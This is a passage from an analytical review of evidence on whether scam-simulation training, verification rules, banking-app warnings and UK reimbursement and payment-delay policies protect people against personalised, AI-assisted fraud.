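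The missing experiment need not be very large. In Gressel and colleagues' week-long chats, 46% of participants installed an app when the model asked them to. If training halved that rate, about 65 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a drop from 46% to 36% with the same probability would take about 375 per group. That is more practical than it used to be, because a model can do all the chatting. Consent is harder, because people who know that a fake fraudster will contact them are already forewarned. Researchers could ask volunteers to agree to an unannounced test sometime in the following months. They would also need honest strangers to contact the same people, to find out whether the trained group had simply stopped trusting anyone.

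## Where the analogy with persuasion inoculation fails

Until someone runs that experiment, the main reason to expect simulated scams to protect people against tailored and adaptive fraud is the analogy with inoculation. There is a good case for the analogy, but it fails, at least partly, in six ways.

### The case for teaching techniques

Scam stories change quickly, but fraudsters reuse the same techniques, such as urgency, false claims of authority and a small first request that leads to larger ones. Roy and colleagues built their game ShieldUp! on this observation, and argue that someone who has recognised a technique in one setting can spot it in another.

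Scams with very different stories can use the same trick. *Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2009) draws on several hundred scams recreated for *The Real Hustle*, a BBC television series that tricked members of the public on hidden camera and then returned their money. In one, a woman sells a car from the driveway of a house that isn't hers. Two men posing as police officers burst in, "arrest" her, and order the frightened buyer to stay in the kitchen while all three drive off with the car and the money. In another, she tries to buy an expensive necklace, and the same two men arrest her for paying with counterfeit notes and take the necklace away as evidence, leaving the jeweller grateful to them. A jeweller who had learned about the fake arrest from the car scam might have recognised it in the shop.

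The same techniques also recur in larger collections of scams. In *PsyScam*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) labelled the techniques in 1,126 scam reports, using a language model to suggest labels and people to check them. They applied the label "authority and impersonation" 686 times. Messages about unpaid road tolls in Arizona, Florida, California and other states had different wording and senders but the same combination of authority and urgency. *Persuasion and Phishing* (2024) reports authority in 116 of 200 phishing emails.

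Some experiments also support cross-protection. In some of McGuire's experiments, students resisted arguments that their lesson had left out. In Scheibe and colleagues' staged telephone scam, a warning about a different scam still helped after four weeks.

But "authority" is so broad a label that it fits almost any message from a bank, an employer or a government. The mix of techniques also changes. *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024) describes an analysis in which appeals to commitment and scarcity became more common in phishing emails over the years. More importantly, these counts covered only fraudulent messages. They suggest that a lesson on authority will stay relevant, but not that customers who recognise authority will know which messages to refuse.

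The table compares scam training with the two kinds of protection that gave it its vocabulary.

| | Vaccine | Persuasion inoculation | Scam training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened dose | A weakened germ or part of one | A weak counterargument and its refutation | An imitation scam with feedback |
| What the person must do later | Nothing deliberate | Hold on to a belief | Decide whether a new message is genuine |
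| What the real attack shares with the dose | Molecules on the germ | An attack on the same belief | Perhaps only a technique |
| Cost of overreacting | Mostly brief side effects | Rejecting a sound argument | Rejecting genuine messages, possibly every day |
| How the attack changes | Random mutation and selection | The researcher fixes it in advance | The fraudster changes it on purpose |

### Holding a belief and judging a message

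McGuire's students already believed that people should brush their teeth after every meal, so when they read an essay attacking that belief, the right response was always to keep it. Someone who gets an email about a parcel has no earlier belief about it, and the email may be genuine or a scam, so they can't respond correctly just by standing firm. McGuire could therefore measure success as a smaller change in belief, but scam training needs a measure such as d', on which someone who refuses everything scores no better than chance.

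The motivation also differs. McGuire expected people to want to defend a truism once they saw that it was open to attack, whereas the target of a false job offer usually wants the offer to be real.

A defender of the analogy can answer that scam training also protects a belief, though a more general one. "My bank will never ask me to move my money to keep it safe" is much like McGuire's truisms. Most customers would probably agree with it, few have had to defend it, and the fraudster has to overturn it. A lesson can refute the fraudster's argument in advance, as McGuire did. Robb and Wendel's successful trainees could also rely on one fact, the address ssa.gov.

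This is a good answer wherever there is a rule without exceptions, but many frauds don't break an obvious rule. A recruit who has learned that "an honest employer never asks a recruit for money" could miss one fake employer in Ma and colleagues' collection, who promised to send a cheque to buy a laptop, a phone and software, because that looks like the opposite of asking for money. It is even harder to find a rule that distinguishes a new friend from a fraudster in the first weeks of an online friendship.

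### Messages that make no argument

A refutation needs an argument to refute, such as the claim that yearly check-ups would overwhelm medical facilities, but many scam messages only make a factual claim. One target in the PsyScam collection got a text about an unpaid $6.99 ticket for driving in a lane reserved for cars with passengers. The target hadn't been on a motorway or toll road for many months but paid after a second, threatening message. Another target got a text about an unpaid toll in Florida but hadn't been there for about ten years. They entered their number plate on the toll operator's real website and found they owed nothing. Skill in argument would not have shown whether they owed the toll, because the message contained no faulty reasoning.

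The dull notices that caught so many employees at UC San Diego Health are an even harder case, because an email about the vacation policy contains hardly any argument for a lesson to refute.

The best defence of the analogy is that a false alert relies on an unstated argument: the message carries the toll company's name, so the company sent it, so the recipient owes the money. A lesson can refute the first step by showing how easily anyone can copy a name or logo. This refutation works against every impostor, but it applies equally to the real toll company's messages, so the recipient still doesn't know whether they owe $6.99.

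Some evidence also suggests that when training works, it is not because of refutation. Lain and colleagues found that employees who got training material improved no more than those who got only a warning of consequences. In *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?* (Sharevski and Jachim, 2022), Amazon's voice assistant taught one group six principles of persuasion, with examples. Some of these trainees explained their correct answers with facts about the supposed sender rather than with the principles. One rejected an email because the US Centers for Disease Control already published its COVID-19 figures free of charge. Another rejected a phishing email about pandemic relief, supposedly from a university, in the mistaken belief that the relief law funded local governments but not universities. Such knowledge is closer to the supporting reasons in McGuire's experiments than to the refutations.

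### Honest messages use the same techniques

Van der Heijden and Allodi (2019) point out in *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* that any attempt to influence people, including an honest message, uses some version of the fraudster's techniques, so these techniques may be a poor way to tell genuine messages from fraudulent ones. Working with more than 80,000 emails from a large European financial organisation, they used the techniques to build a method for predicting which phishing attacks would get the most clicks, so that staff could deal with those first. The techniques thus help to estimate how dangerous a message is after someone has identified it as a scam.

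Sharevski and Jachim's experiment illustrates the difficulty for trainees. They divided 120 people into three groups: one got the lesson from Alexa, one got ordinary written advice and one got no training. Everyone judged 14 phishing emails and 14 genuine ones. The groups differed significantly on five of the phishing emails, with the Alexa group doing best on all five, but on none of the genuine emails. One trainee rejected a genuine email from the mayor's office because the mayor was an "authority". Even the five successes are doubtful, because a strict correction for multiple comparisons across the 14 tests would leave only one significant. On that email, people who had read ordinary advice did almost as well as those taught by Alexa (90% and 92% correct).

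How well a technique distinguishes scams from genuine messages depends on how common it is in each. Suppose that 5 messages in 1,000 are scams, and that 60% of scams and 50% of genuine messages invoke authority. A message that invokes authority then has a 0.6% chance of being a scam, compared with 0.5% for messages in general. If only 1% of genuine messages invoked authority, the chance would be about 23%. The counts of techniques in scams can't show whether 50% or 1% is closer to the truth, because they left out genuine messages. But *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* includes links, deadlines and generic greetings in some of its genuine workplace emails because real ones have them too.

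The invented trainee from the section on signal detection shows what this can cost. A lesson raised the trainee's hit rate from 60% to 75% and their false-alarm rate from 20% to 34%. With 5 scams in 1,000 messages, the trainee catches 3 scams before the lesson and 3.75 on average after it, while false alarms rise from 199 to about 338. If *p* is the share of messages that are scams, and ΔF and ΔH are the increases in the false-alarm and hit rates, the number of extra false alarms for each extra scam caught is

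(ΔF / ΔH) × (1 − *p*) / *p* = (0.14 / 0.15) × (0.995 / 0.005) ≈ 186.

The earlier example, with 10 scams in 1,000 messages, gave about 92 extra flagged messages for each additional scam caught, and halving the share of scams doubles that number. If the trainee spent two minutes checking each flagged message, catching one more scam at the lower rate would take about six extra hours. A vaccine has no comparable burden, because its side effects don't return each time a person encounters a harmless microbe.

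These rates assume that people judge their ordinary messages as they would in a test, which is unlikely, since most people don't suspect a fifth of their mail. But real test results lead to a similar imbalance. Kleitman and colleagues found that people who knew about the test judged about three in four emails correctly, whether phishing or genuine. At that accuracy, 1,000 messages containing 5 scams would produce about 249 false alarms, with fewer than four scams caught. The participants chose to seek more information about only 8% of the phishing emails and 7% of the genuine ones, so they seldom settled their doubts by checking.

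Defenders of inoculation have more data to support them on this point than on any other. Simchon and colleagues' meta-analysis found that inoculation improved discrimination without adding suspicion. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, by Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, reports that practice with feedback helps players of inoculation games tell true from false, although the gain in one large trial of Bad News was very small. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) tested exercises that make people examine the addresses of links. Participants fell for fewer phishing emails than an untrained group but did 5% to 7% worse on genuine emails with links, a difference that could be due to chance.

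Against this, *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis found mainly greater suspicion.

Even if the defenders are right about discrimination, the rarity of scams remains a problem. If the invented trainee's false-alarm rate had stayed at 20%, the lesson would clearly have succeeded, yet 98% of the messages the trainee flagged would still have been genuine. Spotting a technique may therefore be a good reason to look further but is seldom enough reason to refuse.

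### Fear, hope and a calm lesson

People are usually calmer when they take a lesson than when they meet a fraudster. In *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately*, Chanenson, Matthews and colleagues (2026) analysed 405 Reddit posts in which people sought help with 12 types of scam, some of them still in progress. They found that fraudsters exploited five main motives, which they call fear, guilt and goodness, trust, hope, and belonging. The person quoted in the title noticed that something felt wrong but went ahead because they desperately needed a job.

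Roy and colleagues worry about "hot" emotional states, in which people act on impulse and overlook what would normally alarm them. This may well happen when a caller threatens someone with arrest. But the job seeker seems to have had a different problem, a lasting need for work. Someone with no other offers may knowingly accept a higher risk of being cheated, and getting better at recognising scams won't change that. Chanenson and colleagues list financial insecurity among the circumstances that make people more likely to engage with a scam and be harmed by it.

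Trainers can try to include this pressure in the lesson. Students in Yuan and colleagues' study said the simulated fraudster's emotional manipulation closely resembled that of real scams, and that having to reply kept them focused. Practice under pressure plausibly prepares people better than a leaflet does. But the students were under no pressure in the test afterwards, so nobody knows whether they would cope better with a frightening call. As in any simulation, they could also end the exercise without losing anything.

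Fear may be the wrong emotion for lessons to arouse. McGuire thought that people had to perceive a threat before they would build a defence. Chanenson and colleagues cite a study of migrant workers who got better at preventing scams when they became less afraid and more confident in their ability to respond. Paying more attention to scam-prevention messages did not help them assess the risks. This doesn't refute McGuire, because perceiving a threat to a belief isn't the same as fearing fraudsters. But it is a reason not to make lessons more frightening in the hope of a stronger effect.

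The Reddit posts can't show that emotion blocks a trained skill. People who felt the same fear and hung up had less reason to ask for help, and Chanenson and colleagues did not compare people with and without training. A direct test would give everyone the same training, then put a randomly chosen half under pressure when the scam arrived.

### When the details are true

A vaccine can protect against a germ because copies of the germ share molecules. Mass-produced scams also share features, such as "Dear customer", an odd web address or a parcel nobody ordered, and many lessons teach people to look for these. A language model can write a scam that has none of these features and includes facts the recipient knows to be true.

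In Francia and colleagues' survey, participants said they would open the link in 47.3% of emails in which a named sender mentioned one of their real colleagues, compared with 31.0% of emails from a department or organisation. Only the most detailed emails could mention a colleague, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the colleague's name. Still, someone who has learned to distrust strangers claiming authority could easily fail to suspect a friendly message from someone who seems to work with a colleague.

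The defender can reply that however well fraudsters tailor a message to the recipient, it must eventually lead to a click, a code or a payment. Participants' comments give this reply some support. Of their 161 remarks about the requested action, 123 counted against the email, whereas 220 of 329 remarks about its personal relevance counted in its favour. A lesson that taught people to disregard the details and examine the request should be almost as useful when the details are true.

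This is probably the defender's strongest reply, but it has two weaknesses. First, participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, so they had good reason to be wary of any request. Second, the request may not look suspicious. Of 95 remarks about gifts, favours and other benefits, 72 counted in the email's favour. In a long conversation, the fraudster can also start with a harmless request. One technique Ma and colleagues looked for begins by asking the target to fill in a form and ends by asking them to invest money.

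Training can be just as effective against personalised messages as against generic ones, even if personalised messages fool more people. Suppose untrained people click on 4% of generic emails and 8% of personalised ones, while trained people click on 3% and 6%. Personalisation doubles the clicks in both groups, but training still prevents a quarter of them. In absolute terms, training prevents more clicks on personalised emails, two per hundred compared with one per hundred for generic emails. If trained people also clicked on 8% of personalised emails, training would be useless against personalisation.

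### An opponent who changes tactics

Fraudsters sometimes turn a defence into part of the trick. Stajano and Wilson describe a version of three-card monte, a street game in which players bet on which of three face-down cards is the winner. An accomplice secretly bends a corner of the winning card, so the player seems certain to win. The dealer then moves the bend to a losing card, and some players have lost thousands of dollars by trusting it. In another scam, a man posing as a police officer gives a barman a pen that supposedly detects counterfeit notes. It is an ordinary green marker, so every forged note passes the test. A caller who poses as the bank's fraud department and recites the bank's own safety advice uses a defence to deceive in much the same way.

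The analogy with vaccination fails partly because a fraudster can change tactics deliberately during a call. Viruses also evolve to escape vaccines, but their mutations arise at random, and new variants usually take months or years to spread.

In a hypothetical example, tactic A fools 10% of people without training and 5% with it, while tactic B fools 8% either way.

| | Tactic A | Tactic B | Fraudster's best result |
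|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| After training | 5% | 8% | 8% |

A trial that used only tactic A would correctly find that training prevented 50% of the scams that would otherwise have succeeded. If a fraudster switches to tactic B, the scam succeeds with 8% of trained people, compared with 10% of untrained people, so the training prevents only 20%.

The calculation assumes that the fraudster knows which tactic works better, can switch freely and gets one attempt per person, and that training does nothing against tactic B. If training instead gave some cross-protection and reduced tactic B's success rate to 6%, protection would be 40%. If the fraudster could try both tactics on each person, and the attempts were independent, training would lower the risk from 17.2% to 12.6%, which is 27% protection.

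The example also suggests why AI-personalised fraud could weaken training without any one tactic becoming more persuasive. A fraudster who sends everyone the same message must choose one tactic. If a share *t* of the recipients are trained, tactic A fools 10% − (5% × *t*) of them on average, which is more than 8% as long as *t* is below 40%. Below that share, the fraudster has no reason to switch to tactic B, and trained people keep their full 50% protection. A language model that adapts to each person could use tactic B only on people whose first replies suggest that tactic A won't work. Trained people would then no longer benefit from being a minority, and their protection would drop to 20%.

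Repeated attempts weaken protection too. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of falling for at least one of 20 is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Halving the risk per attempt to 5% lowers this only to 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). To halve the overall risk, training would have to reduce the risk per attempt to less than 3%.

The training still halves the expected number of successful scams, from two to one, so average losses also halve if every scam costs about the same. The 64% matters more if a single success can empty someone's savings account. The same arithmetic would apply to a vaccine that halved the risk of infection from each exposure, but language models make further scam attempts unusually cheap.

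Real attempts aren't fully independent, because some people fall for scams more readily than others. At the opposite extreme, if a tenth of people fell for every scam and everyone else for none, twenty attempts would fool no more people than one, and a lesson that protected half of that tenth would keep its full 50% effect. The UC San Diego Health trial suggests that real attempts are closer to independent. Employees clicked on about 12% of the lures. If the attempts had been independent, nearly two-thirds of employees would have clicked at least once in eight months, and 56% did.

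A fraudster may not need any technique that a trainee could spot. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy conversations, a model told not to deceive anyone was about as persuasive as one told to manipulate. Training that makes fraudsters use their second-best tactic is arguably still progress, and the next lesson can cover that tactic too. Ma and colleagues needed only nine labels for the techniques in their reports, so fraudsters might eventually run out of good alternatives, but the list is short partly because the labels are broad.

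### Which differences have data behind them

The problem of people mistaking genuine messages for scams has the best evidence. Several experiments have measured these false alarms directly. Researchers disagree about how often training increases them, but the argument based on the rarity of scams holds for any realistic share of scam messages. Field and survey experiments have measured how personalisation affects people's responses, but not how it affects the benefit of training.

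The claim that emotion affects a trained skill still rests mainly on argument, though victims' accounts make it plausible. So does the claim that fraudsters will adapt to training. Fraudsters clearly change their stories and answer objections, but no study has measured whether they switch tactics when more of their targets are trained. The 20% figure comes from invented numbers.

Judging a message is clearly a different task from defending a belief, and a toll notice contains no argument. A fairly cheap experiment could show whether these differences reduce the benefit of a lesson. One group would learn a firm rule about how banks behave, a second would learn to refute one scam story, and a third would learn to spot techniques. All three would then judge the same unfamiliar scams, mixed with genuine messages that use the same techniques.

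## Teaching people to verify, and slowing the payment

Most of the lessons described so far ask people to judge whether a message is genuine. With a verification rule, they don't have to, because they treat every request for money or a code the same way. They might always ring the bank back on the number printed on their card, or never move money during an incoming call. The rule works against a flawless message because it depends on the request, not on how the message looks or sounds. If the caller really was the bank, the customer has lost a few minutes.

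### A call in a familiar voice

Suppose Helen, the customer from the invented bank call, answers an unknown number and hears a clone of her son's voice. The caller says he has crashed a hired car abroad and needs £3,000 within the hour. He uses her son's nickname for her and mentions the right resort. Helen can't hear anything wrong, but she doesn't need to, because her family has agreed that nobody sends money in response to a call. She says she will ring him back on the number saved in her phone. If her son answers from the beach, she will know the call was fake and won't send the money.

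The fraudster's best move is therefore to stop her from ringing. He can say that his phone broke in the crash, that the police allow him only one call, or that there is no time. He can also give her the number of a "lawyer", who is an accomplice. These excuses are hard to dismiss because phones do break in real accidents. The family also needs to agree on what to do if Helen can't reach her son, or that failure becomes a reason to pay. She might ring his wife, or find the hotel's number herself, and send nothing until someone she already knows confirms the story.

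*PITCH* (2024), a paper on detecting cloned voices during calls, claims that people can often foil a caller imitating a relative by calling back, staying calm and asking personal questions, but it does not test this. Personal questions are probably the weakest of these precautions, since the answers may be on social media.

Calling back works only when the fraudster impersonates someone the target can reach by another route. A man who met his "investment adviser" online has only the number the adviser gave him. He may also make the payment when he is not on the phone with anyone. Investment fraud, the costliest kind in the FBI's figures, can therefore get past both rules.

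### Whether people follow the rules

There is little measured evidence on whether rehearsing a rule such as ringing back on a known number helps. None of the simulated-scam experiments described earlier tested whether practice made people follow it.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Clear instructions about what never to disclose seemed to help in Figueiredo and colleagues' non-randomised calls. Making a plan for getting off the telephone also seemed to help in the AARP study. Such a plan is close to a verification rule, and making one is a form of practice. Trainees in ScamPilot often told the simulated grandmother to check the story, but recommending a check to someone else is easier than hanging up on a frightened relative.

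A prompt during the call could remind people of the rule. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) tested spoken warnings on imitation scam calls with legally blind and sighted people, and found that participants heeded them. But the calls ended with a request to "press one", so the result does not show whether a warning would stop anyone from giving away bank details later in a call.

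Google has built a narrow version of "no banking during a call" into Android phones. According to Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps*, the phone shows a warning and makes users wait 30 seconds before continuing if they open a participating financial app while sharing their screen on a call with a number not in their contacts. Android Authority's *Android's in-call scam protection goes live in the US* (2025) repeats Google's statement that the feature has helped thousands of people in the UK, but without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have stopped anyway.

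### Reports that protect other people

The evidence on reporting suspicious emails is better, and employees' reports can be useful even if some are wrong. Over 15 months, staff in Lain and colleagues' first study reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the experiment. About half were harmless and another third were spam. An automatic filter dealt with most of them, leaving the company's specialists about three emails to examine every two days.

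About 10% of the reports of imitation emails arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that 8 to 25 of every 100 employees who received a phishing email would report it, and that the first report would very probably come within five minutes. The estimate of five minutes holds at the top of their range. If each report independently has a 10% chance of arriving that quickly, the chance of at least one is 93% with 25 reports but only 57% with 8. Within half an hour, even 8 reports would give a chance of about 94%. The figures for a whole campaign are estimates because the company sent its imitation emails at random times, whereas a fraudster might send them all at once.

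The system also caught real attacks. In the last five months, employees reported real phishing 918 times. The team searched for similar emails and traced 252 large campaigns with 28,830 emails, or about 31 for every report. AI-personalised emails would be harder to trace this way, and people may also report them less often, as they did in Francia and colleagues' survey.

### Help while reading a suspect conversation

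Tan, See and Kok (2025), in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, tried showing people what a scammer would probably say next. If a stranger then says much the same thing, the target has reason to think the stranger is following a script. In a conversation with a real friend, the predicted message should look absurd.

Seventy-eight volunteers judged eight text conversations, half of them scams. Some saw only the conversation, while others also saw a predicted reply and a score for how likely the conversation was to be a scam. Accuracy was 89.6% without this help and 95.2% with it, and those with help also did slightly better on genuine conversations. Most of the gain came from one fake job offer, which 64% of people recognised without help and about 95% with it.

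However, Tan and colleagues had written the help themselves, setting the scores according to the right answers and paraphrasing the scammer's actual next message. People still misjudged about one conversation in twenty, even though following the score would have got every one right, and a real system would also make mistakes.

In a second experiment with the same volunteers, a small OpenAI model wrote a verdict and an explanation for each conversation. Accuracy was 93.5% with this help and 95.1% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The test was too easy to show much improvement, and current models would probably explain scams better. The experiments so far show that people can use a nearly perfect hint, but they don't establish that a working system would protect them.

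### Warnings and exits in a banking app

A bank can intervene later, when the customer is about to pay. In *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) tested this on authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which victims make the transfer themselves. In a simulated banking app, 8,958 UK adults each dealt with three payment requests: a bill for a new kitchen, a laptop sold on Facebook Marketplace and a tax demand. One of the three was fraudulent, and participants had an incentive to avoid it and make the two genuine payments.

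Akesson and colleagues varied three features of the app. Some versions had prominent buttons for cancelling the payment or saving it for later. Some warned customers in text about how much money they could lose. Some asked about the payment and showed warnings mainly when it looked risky. Combining these features gave eight versions, and the table shows results for four of them.

| Version of the app | Made the fraudulent payment | Genuine payments made |
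|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 57% |
| Buttons added | 10% | 43% |
| Targeted warnings | no significant change | 65% |
| Targeted warnings and buttons | 4% | 50% |

If a refused payment counts as calling the request a scam, these figures give approximate values for discrimination (d') and response bias (c). With only the buttons, which made it easy to stop a payment, d' rose just from 0.95 to 1.11 while c moved from −0.30 to −0.73, so people had mainly become more willing to stop any payment. With the buttons and targeted warnings that indicated when to stop together, d' rose to 1.75, a much larger gain than most of the training experiments achieved.

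Much of that gain came from information a real bank may not have. The app always flagged the fraudulent payment, and its less accurate version erred only by also flagging some genuine ones. Participants also knew that some requests might be fraudulent. Akesson and colleagues think this made them more suspicious of genuine payments than usual, so the harm to honest customers may be smaller in practice.

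Text warnings about losing money wore off quickly, while the buttons kept working. On average, the warnings reduced the number of people who made the fraudulent payment by 18%, but they no longer had a significant effect when the fraud came third. *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, from the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, likewise suggests that showing fewer warnings, and only on risky payments, could prevent people from tapping through them by habit. *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* (Gulesci, 2024) registers a trial for the Central Bank of Ireland that would compare general tips, tips about the particular scam and a visual warning among 3,000 people, but lists no results.

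### Making banks pay

Liability rules give banks a reason to act even when the victim suspects nothing. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of APP fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. Even a convincing scam needs an account to receive the money, and the firm that holds that account bears half the reimbursement, so it has a reason to look for accounts that fraudsters use.

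Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, estimates that the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration.

It is hard to know how much of the fall the rule caused, because it applied to every firm at once, leaving no comparison group. Frontier Economics points out that the firms with the worst records improved most. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. The new incentive should produce this pattern, but firms tend to improve after an unusually bad period anyway, and those with the most fraud had the most room to reduce it.

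The estimate also covers only scams that victims reported within six months. Investment scams may take 18 months on average to come to light, so the estimate leaves out most of the long frauds in which a language model could be especially useful.

Some of the fraud may have moved to other kinds of payment. Reported losses from transfers abroad, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing before the rule. In *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund*, Cavaglieri reports for the consumer organisation Which? that fraudsters increasingly persuade victims to approve card payments instead of bank transfers. None of this proves that the rule caused the shift, but most of the firms and organisations Frontier Economics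 consulted believed fraudsters were adapting.

Guaranteed refunds could also make customers careless. There is no sign of this yet, but only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in early 2025, so it has had little chance to change their behaviour. According to the PSR (2026), victims got back 88% of the money they lost in eligible cases during the first 18 months, and firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. Frontier Economics also counts losses that the rule excludes, and puts the refunded share at 65%, up from 54% before the rule. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* schedules a formal consultation on the policy for December 2026.

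### Delays and coached victims

Banks can also delay suspicious payments. According to the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, firms have been able since 30 October 2024 to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Frontier Economics did not evaluate this power separately, so its effect is unknown. Frontier did find that stronger controls had made some payments slower or more awkward, mainly risky ones such as transfers abroad, but that use of the UK's instant payment system kept growing.

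There are good reasons to expect a payment delay to help. In *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026), urgency was the cue most strongly associated with paying, and the paper calls for randomised trials of cooling-off periods. Stopping a payment is also easier than retrieving it. In the UK, victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. *I Don't Think It's a Scam* (2026), a study of online posts by families of older victims, found similarly low rates. Of the Reddit posts that involved access to a bank account and stated an outcome, 9.5% described a recovery.

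But a delay also gives the fraudster time. He can ring Helen each day to say the bank is being obstructive, or coach her to tell the bank she is paying a builder. A warning system that relies on her answers would then classify the payment as safe. Nobody coached the participants in Akesson and colleagues' experiment, so their 4% is weak evidence of how a customer would behave with a fraudster coaching her by phone.

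It is also unclear how often fraudsters succeed in coaching customers to lie to their bank, though Tan and colleagues cite press reports of bank staff who tried and failed to talk customers out of a transfer. A customer who believes the fraudster may see the bank's questions as an obstacle. Practice could help if it also taught people that anyone who tells them to lie to their bank is a fraudster.
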